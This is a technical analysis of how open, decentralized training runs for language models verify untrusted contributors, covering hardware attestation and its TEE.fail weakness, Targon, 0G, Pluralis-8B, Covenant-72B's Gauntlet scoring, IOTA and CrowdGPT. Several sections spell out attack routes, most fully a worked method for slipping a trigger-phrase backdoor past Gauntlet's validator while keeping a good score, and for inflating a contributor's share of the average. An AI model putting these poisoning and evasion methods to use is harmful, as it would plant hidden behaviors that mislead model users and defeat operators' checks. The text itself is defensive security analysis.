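Recomputation does not depend on the contributor's keys, so it can catch a wrong result even when the machine's attestation report is forged. According to the survey, having more independent operators run the same computation makes errors easier to catch, but it also makes it harder to keep secrets.

The operator should choose the sampling rate for attested machines as if some of their reports were false, because checking these machines less often gives contributors a reason to forge reports. Suppose the operator recomputes 10% of the steps from unattested machines but only 1% from attested ones. A contributor who submits ten false steps then has a 65% chance of getting caught without attestation and a 10% chance with it, which is a good reason to spend $1,000 on a forged report.

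Deposits can still deter people who cheat to get paid, but they do not help much against an attacker who wants the weights. A machine's owner can extract the weights, do all the training correctly, get the deposit back and keep the copy.

Home contributors who can afford the deposit can join a run that relies on recomputation and deposits, but attestation adds nothing to the checks on their gaming cards.

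### Better memory protection

Fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors offer an optional integrity mode. According to an Intel technical paper (2026), the processor stores a 28-bit authentication code with each small block of memory and checks it on every read. Intel recommends the mode against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses. TEE.fail only records encrypted values, so a code that detects changes doesn't obviously protect against it.

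The codes also take up space that the memory would otherwise use for error correction. Intel acknowledges that this reduces reliability. Turning the mode on protects against deliberate changes but weakens protection against accidental bit flips.

Software can hide some of the repetition. A comment under Schneier's post quotes a stopgap from the TEE.fail researchers, which adds a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data before encryption. This doubles the memory the data needs. A training program could protect its upload key this way with little overhead, but the overhead would be large for billions of weights. Changing the training program would also leave Intel's own attestation software unchanged.

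A full repair needs new processors. Sakurai considers waiting for them unrealistic as of 2026, partly because the stronger encryption in desktop SGX was slow. The survey describes a longer-term project, the Trustless TEE Initiative, whose planned chips would regenerate a key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip would tend to destroy those variations. The component that regenerates the key is a four-year program on its own.

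Such chips could keep a run open to home contributors, but only if manufacturers put them in consumer computers and connected them to a protected GPU. Darkbloom, a project that runs trained AI models on people's Macs, tries to work with existing consumer hardware. Apple's security chip holds the keys, and the operating system keeps the owner out of the program. According to the survey, this barrier is comparable in strength to a hardened software container and much weaker than hardware memory encryption.

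### Targon: anonymous owners and Intel processors

Targon is a network on which anonymous companies and individuals rent out servers for AI work. Its developer, Manifold Labs, wrote a white paper with two Intel employees, so both companies have an interest in presenting the system as secure. In the paper, *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) assume that a hostile provider has full physical control of the machine but cannot forge attestation signatures.

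TEE.fail had contradicted the second assumption five months earlier. Targon calls for fifth- or sixth-generation Xeons, and Intel's notice about the attack lists both. The white paper lists several threats as out of scope, including theft of the chipmakers' root keys, but does not mention devices attached to the memory.

Targon has sensible safeguards against owners who control only the software. The table shows how each would hold up against an owner who had extracted the processor's key. Its entries are inferences from the published design; Chuang and colleagues do not report a test on Targon.

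| Safeguard | Purpose | With an extracted key |
|---|---|---|
| Targon releases the disk's encryption key only after attestation | Keeps the owner from reading the disk | A forged report can pass |
| Each virtual machine works from only one internet address | Stops the owner from moving it elsewhere | The owner can keep the same address |
| Attestation repeats about every 72 minutes with a new random number | Detects changes and old reports | The owner can sign new reports |
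| The CPU's report includes the GPU's | Ties the two together | The owner can sign a false combination |

Patidar and colleagues write that no mechanism exists to tamper with a running program or leak model weights. The attacks demonstrated such a mechanism for an owner with physical access, the kind of owner the paper describes. Targon's case would be much stronger if it also required proof that each server was in a trusted data center, but it could then no longer accept anonymous owners' hardware in any location.

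Targon's GPU network requires data-center GPUs and server processors, which largely excludes home contributors. The address rule would also cause problems at home, because many internet providers change their customers' addresses, and a GPU provider permanently loses access to its virtual machine if its address changes.

### 0G: a proof for every training step

0G, a company that sells computing and storage through a blockchain network, makes broader claims about training. Its post *Why verification matters for decentralized AI training*, from around March 2026, says that even a machine's owner cannot inspect or tamper with code in a TEE. According to the post, the hardware signs an attestation for each training step and other machines check it before they apply the update, producing a model in which "every training step is provably correct".

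Attestation would not prove that a result is correct even if nobody could extract a key, because a genuine processor with a faulty multiplier can sign a wrong result. An owner who has extracted a key can also sign a statement about a training step that never ran, and a blockchain would preserve that false statement permanently, just as it would a true one.

The post is also vague about the hardware. The TEEs it names, such as Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV and Arm's TrustZone, are all CPU features, while large training runs do most of their arithmetic on GPUs. 0G promises single-digit percentage overhead, but Asad and Grunseid measured higher overhead when training on eight protected B200s.

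0G acknowledges that not every machine can take part and that users have to trust the hardware supply chain. It also notes that deposits alone may not stop a contributor whose slightly biased updates look useful. But a forged attestation would let the same contributor present those updates as the genuine output of approved software.

0G recommends financial incentives for broad participation, with TEEs added for the steps whose integrity matters most. Using both is sensible, but attackers also have the most reason to target the steps that TEEs would protect. 0G estimates that large training runs now cost more than $100 million, while the equipment for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000.

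## How open training runs screen and contain contributors

Gaming cards cannot provide hardware attestation, so a run that accepts them needs other defenses. Pluralis-8B trained on 500 billion tokens between May 14 and June 23, 2026. Only Pluralis's own machines ran the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps. After that, strangers could join the five middle stages, with about 60 contributor machines allowed at a time. In all, 176 owners contributed 330 machines, according to Avraham and colleagues.

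Agora has five main defenses against bad contributors:

| Defense | Stops a faulty card? | Stops a cheat? | Stops a saboteur? | Relies on honest software on the contributor's machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware minimums | No | No | No | Partly |
| Check for an unmodified program | No | Only a careless one | Only a careless one | Yes |
| Signed credentials | Once someone finds the fault | Once someone catches them | Once someone catches them | No |
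| Catch-up period | Only if the connection also fails | No | No | Yes |
| Self-termination | If the fault is obvious | No | No | Yes |

### Getting into the run

Pluralis accepted only machines with certain GPU models, at least 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, at least 80 gigabytes of main memory, a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. The main-memory requirement alone excluded most gaming PCs, which usually have 16 to 64 gigabytes.

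These minimums keep out machines that would slow down the others, but they do not test whether a card calculates correctly. An operator can measure a contributor's connection directly, but relies on the contributor's software to report the GPU model and memory size. Contributors gain little by lying about their hardware, because Agora's trainers measure how quickly each machine returns its work and send less to slow ones. However, a machine that quickly returned invented numbers would receive more work.

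Agora's admission service, the Authorizer, also checks that the machine is running an unmodified copy of the training program. Avraham and colleagues present this as protection against participants who might corrupt gradients or poison the model. The protection is weak without trusted hardware, because an altered program can send the hash of the original. The check still helps turn away outdated copies and clumsy modifications. Pluralis rejected 3.3 million join requests, 89% of them because the run was full. Fewer than 0.5% failed because of a modified or outdated program, a closed network port, an invalid access token or a similar problem.

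Each admitted machine receives a credential containing its identity, its public key and an expiry time, signed by the Authorizer. When two machines connect, each checks the signature on the other's credential and confirms that the other holds the matching private key, so an outsider who copies a credential cannot use it. This credential check is the only one of the five defenses that works without any honest software on the contributor's side, but a saboteur who passes admission still gets a valid credential.

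The credentials expire quickly, so Pluralis can remove a machine by refusing to renew its credential. It can also bar everything registered to one account. Both measures require Pluralis to know which machine is misbehaving, and a barred owner can come back if they can open another account.

The cap on contributors limits how many places an attacker can take at once, but a patient attacker could take more as they became free. Machines were admitted from 208 internet addresses, and 106 of those addresses had more than one admission.

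### The catch-up period

A new machine starts from saved weights that are usually out of date by the time the download finishes. If they are more than three steps old, the machine receives averaged weights for 400 steps, long enough to refresh all its weights, without contributing to the average. It then processes real text for another 100 steps so that the optimizer's running averages can adjust, but its weights are still left out of the average. At the run's average speed, these 500 steps take about eight hours.

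Having machines catch up before their weights counted worked well for its main purpose. Avraham and colleagues saw no significant jumps in the loss or gradients when machines finished catching up. The delay also gave the system time to drop machines with unreliable connections.

The catch-up period does not test a contributor's calculations, though. During its last 100 steps, other people's machines already train on the activations and gradients that the contributor's machine sends them. In the published pseudo-code, the contributor's own program also determines whether it needs to catch up and sets its own weight in the average to zero. A contributor could alter the program to report that it is up to date and take full part immediately.

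### Machines that remove themselves

A monitor shuts down Agora's program after a GPU failure or an invalid gradient, or when the machine loses its network connection, nearly runs out of main memory, or fails two of its last three averaging rounds. The monitor would not react to a finite error like the 5.1% that Ma and colleagues measured on a faulty node, and a dishonest owner can switch it off.

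The rule about invalid gradients could remove honest machines. An honest machine in stage three calculates its gradients from those that stage four sends back. If a saboteur in stage four returned "not a number" values, the honest machine's gradients would also become invalid, and it would shut itself down while the saboteur stayed in the run. The trainers relay these values and could filter them out, but Avraham and colleagues do not describe such a filter.

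Agora also limits the norm of each machine's gradient before the optimizer uses it. Data-center runs often clip the gradient of the whole model to a norm of 1, but that would require all seven stages to exchange their norms and wait for one another at every step. Pluralis gave each stage its own limit τ instead. If every stage has an equal share of the squared norm, then

$$7\tau^2 = 1, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\sqrt7} \approx 0.378$$

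The last stage had twice this limit because its gradients were consistently larger. Clipping on an honest machine can contain a huge but finite gradient from a saboteur in the next stage, but it also shrinks the useful gradients from other texts in the same step. Clipping gives no protection on the saboteur's own machine.

### What Pluralis kept for itself

Pluralis's strongest defense was to keep the most sensitive work on its own machines. It ran eight machines in the first stage, 16 in the last and four in each middle stage. Its machines did all the averaging, and it apparently ran the trainers too.

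Contributors therefore never handled the training text or calculated the loss. They could not swap an assigned file for a poisoned one, as a contributor could in a run like Covenant-72B. They also could not change one another's weights during averaging. Avraham and colleagues kept contributors out of the averaging for reliability, because if a contributor doing it left halfway through, no machine in the stage would receive the average for that portion of the weights.

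But the average still includes whatever contributors submit. In one middle stage, 12 of the 16 machines belonged to contributors. Agora gives each machine a share of the average in proportion to the number of text sequences it has processed since the last round, and in the pseudo-code this number comes from the machine itself. Suppose that each of the 16 machines has really processed 2,560 sequences, so that each should have a share of 6.25%. If one of them reports 25,600, its share becomes

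$$\frac{25{,}600}{25{,}600 + 15 \times 2{,}560} = 40\%$$

Pluralis could check these numbers against the number of sequences the trainers sent to each machine. It could also reject weights unusually far from those of its own four replicas. Avraham and colleagues describe neither check. They measured how far replicas drifted apart, but only on Pluralis's machines, and they expect that contributors' machines drifted further.

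Pluralis also kept so much of the work that the run depended less on strangers than you would expect from its 330 machines. The first and last stages held 12 of the model's 32 blocks and 30% of the computing capacity. If Pluralis's machines in the middle stages were as powerful as its other machines, the company supplied about 56% of the capacity.

### Mixed hardware and missing machines

The Pluralis-8B training run processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its GPUs could theoretically perform. This is 63% of the efficiency of a similarly sized Llama model trained on H100s in a data center, which is a good result for machines connected over the internet.

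The RTX PRO 6000 was the most powerful card, with about 40% more peak capacity than the L40S, but machines using it processed fewer batches a minute on average (95, compared with 108 for the L40S). The L40S machines tended to have shorter network delays, which may explain much of the difference.

The model also learned about as well as it would have in a data center. Avraham and colleagues compared it with a data-center run that used the same model design and sparse averaging, and the data-center run's loss was only slightly lower. The comparison covered only the first 27,000 steps.

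A test on a one-billion-parameter model created larger differences in speed by giving some machines slower connections. The busiest machines processed about ten times as much text as the slowest, and the loss still generally followed that of a run with equal machines. This shows that Agora tolerates very unequal workloads. However, all the machines had L40S cards, so the test did not cover rounding differences between GPU models, and it did not cover cards that calculate wrongly.

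In another test on the small model, the researchers made machines stall or disconnect during averaging. Some failed in every round but stayed in the run, as an uncooperative contributor might. The loss fell much more slowly while fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed each round, and training recovered once the failing machines were gone. The 85% threshold is rough because it comes from a single run with several kinds of failure, one after another.

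In a stage with 16 machines, two failures leave 87.5% taking part and three leave 81%. Three saboteurs in one stage might therefore slow training noticeably just by withholding their weights. This attack is easy to detect, though, because Pluralis's averaging machines can identify which machines failed to send data, and Pluralis can refuse to renew those machines' credentials.

### Scoring uploads in Covenant-72B

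Covenant-72B instead lets contributors change the training program as they like, and a validator measures whether their uploads improve the model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced this scoring system, called Gauntlet, for an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

The validator calculates the loss on a small sample of text *D*, applies one contributor's pseudo-gradient Δ, and calculates the loss again:

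$$\text{LossScore}(\Delta, D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)$$

Here β is a small step size, and a positive score means the upload helped. The validator computes the score twice, once with text it assigned to the contributor and once with random text.

Suppose that an honest contributor's upload lowers the loss from 2.510 to 2.503 on its assigned text and from 2.500 to 2.496 on random text. A second contributor copies this upload, and a third has a badly faulty card:

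| Contributor | Score on assigned text | Score on random text |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Copier | 0.0039 | 0.0040 |
| Faulty card | −0.021 | −0.020 |

The honest contributor does better on the assigned text because the upload comes from training on it. The copier has different assigned text, which the copied upload never used, so its two scores differ only by chance. Gauntlet keeps a running average μ of these comparisons:

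$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)s$$

where *s* is 1 if the score on assigned text is higher and −1 if it is lower, and γ sets how slowly the average changes. Over many rounds, μ rises toward 1 for a contributor who reliably trains on the assigned text and stays near 0 for a copier.

The validator also ranks the uploads by their scores on random text, which puts the faulty card's upload last. It uses ranks because the scores vary widely from round to round, even for a contributor whose behavior doesn't change. A rating system like those used in competitive games combines the ranks from many rounds. Gauntlet multiplies this rating by μ and averages the uploads from the contributors with the highest results.

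Quicker checks cover more contributors. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each upload had to arrive on time and in the right format, and the contributor had to send a few of its current weights to show that its model was within about three updates of the validator's. Each failed check multiplied μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row removed about three-quarters of it.

The payment formula in that run also discouraged people from splitting their hardware among many registrations. Payment rose with the square of a contributor's lead over the lowest score, so one registration with a lead of 10 earned as much as 100 registrations with a lead of 1. This does not deter a saboteur who wants to get more updates included in the average rather than earn money.

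Unlike most of Agora's checks, the loss test does not depend on what a contributor's software reports. It is good at catching copied work and faults that make the model clearly worse. It cannot verify that a contributor calculated correctly, so a small error will usually pass. A contributor who lowers the precision to save time will also pass if the upload is just as useful, and this is not cheating under Gauntlet's rules.

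### Limits on one bad upload

Testing every contributor in each round would take the validator too long. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, it compared five uploads per round. Covenant-72B had an average of 24.4 contributors submitting uploads each round, so testing five per round would reach each contributor about once every five rounds.

One bad test may not exclude a contributor with a good record. If γ is 0.9, for example, a single bad comparison lowers μ from 1 to 0.8. The ranking also ignores how bad an upload is, so the worst upload ranks last whether it is slightly worse than the others or would ruin the model. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a single harmful upload could enter the average before the contributor's score falls.

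According to Lidin and colleagues, Covenant-72B therefore also scales each upload relative to the median norm so that no contributor can dominate the average. Suppose five uploads have norms of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50, the last from an attacker. Scaling the attacker's upload to the median of 1.0 shrinks it by 98%. The mean would be a poor reference because the attacker's upload raises it to 10.8.

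The 1.2-billion-parameter run set a stricter limit. It scaled every upload to the same overall magnitude, added the uploads together, and kept only the sign of each value in the total, so every weight moved by the same small amount. Both methods work well against oversized uploads, whether caused by a flipped exponent bit or an attack, but neither corrects an upload of normal size that pushes the model in a harmful direction.

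The Covenant-72B run averaged uploads from a mean of 16.9 contributors per round, although it had room for 20 and usually received uploads from more than 20. Some uploads probably failed a check, but the published totals do not separate faulty, copied and weak ones.

### A harmful upload with a good score

A saboteur can do all the assigned training and add a small harmful change to the result. For small steps, the score is approximately

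$$\text{LossScore}(\Delta, D) \approx \beta\,\nabla L(\theta, D)\cdot\Delta$$

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss on the test text. If the harmful change is at right angles to that gradient, adding it leaves the score almost the same. A change that makes the model give a false answer after a rare phrase could come close to this, because the validator's random text would hardly ever contain the phrase.

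Suppose that the harmful part is at right angles to the honest part and one-third as long. The combined upload is then √(1 + 1/9) = 1.054 times as long as the honest one. Scaling it back to normal length lowers both scores by about 5%:

| | Honest upload | With the harmful part |
|---|---|---|
| Score on assigned text | 0.0070 | 0.0066 |
| Score on random text | 0.0040 | 0.0038 |

The score on assigned text is still higher, so μ keeps rising. The saboteur's rank might fall slightly, but training on more text could raise it again. In the earlier run, Lidin and colleagues found that contributors who processed more data scored better.

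After scaling, the harmful part is 32% as long as a normal upload. Averaged with 19 other uploads, it moves the model by 1.6% of a normal upload's length per round. If the saboteur repeats it every round, 63 rounds add up to one normal upload in the harmful direction. Covenant-72B completed 63 rounds in less than a day. The other contributors' training might undo some of the change, but probably not much if their text never contained the rare phrase.

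Contributors and operators also have to trust the validators. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, several validators scored contributors, but the one with the most money at stake chose which uploads went into the average and gave newcomers the saved weights. A dishonest validator in that position could do far more damage than any single contributor.

### IOTA and CrowdGPT

Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *INCENTIVISED ORCHESTRATED TRAINING ARCHITECTURE (IOTA)*, describe a system that splits a model by layers, as Agora does, but checks contributors by recomputation. A validator picks a contributor at random, copies its weights when all the machines synchronize, and repeats part of its work. The contributor does not know when this is happening. The validator then compares its own activations and gradients, *b*, with the contributor's, *a*, by cosine similarity:

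$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Checking results this way tolerates rounding differences between GPU models, and invented numbers would almost certainly fail. But cosine similarity ignores length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) count as identical. It also barely changes with small errors: one at right angles to the correct result and 1% as long lowers it only to 0.99995. A saboteur could probably hide errors that small, as with the error limits in TAO. Comparing the vectors' lengths as well would at least catch results of the wrong length.

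Quinque and colleagues also propose CLASP, which compares the losses of texts that took different routes through the contributors' machines. A machine that returns invented activations should raise the loss on every route that includes it. Pluralis could try something similar, because Agora's trainers have the route and the loss for each text. The method would work less well against false gradients, because each text's loss is computed before its backward pass begins. IOTA's first release did not include CLASP.

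CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, the model card for a community training project, predates the training itself. It lists a hash for each file of random starting weights, so contributors can detect a damaged or altered download. The card describes no check on the updates that contributors send back. Published hashes could not check these updates, because nobody knows the correct hash of a new update in advance.

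The card also gives two sizes for the model, about 657 million and 502 million parameters. The listed design matches the larger number, while the file sizes match the smaller one. CrowdGPT may have enlarged the vocabulary without updating the whole card.

### What a run without known attackers can show

Avraham and colleagues tested Agora with machines that stalled, disconnected or withheld their weights, but not with machines that sent false activations, gradients or weights. They report no attack on the public run. The main text of the Covenant-72B report describes no deliberately harmful contributors either.

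Lidin and colleagues come closest to reporting misbehavior by contributors. They write that scaling every upload to the same norm greatly reduced the impact of bad contributors in practice. This supports norm limits, but a saboteur who knows the scoring rules would adapt to them. The documents for IOTA and CrowdGPT were published before the full training runs they describe, so they cannot show how well the defenses worked.

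The completed runs provide good evidence about accidental hardware errors. Pluralis-8B trained on hundreds of contributor machines with several GPU models, and machines left constantly, yet its loss stayed close to the data-center comparison. If these cards had often made errors large enough to disrupt training, the effect would probably have been visible in the loss.

The evidence about sabotage is much weaker, because a saboteur can train a hidden behavior into the model without changing the ordinary loss. Even if all 176 owners in Pluralis-8B were honest, the share of saboteurs among people who volunteer for such runs could still be as high as 1.7%, at the 95% confidence level. At that share, another run with 176 owners would have a 95% chance of including at least one saboteur. A more valuable model would probably attract more saboteurs.

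An operator could learn more by secretly entering some of its own machines in a small test run as attackers. Some could overstate how much text they have processed, while others try to teach the model a harmless response to a secret phrase. The operator would know how many attackers there were and could count how many the defenses caught.
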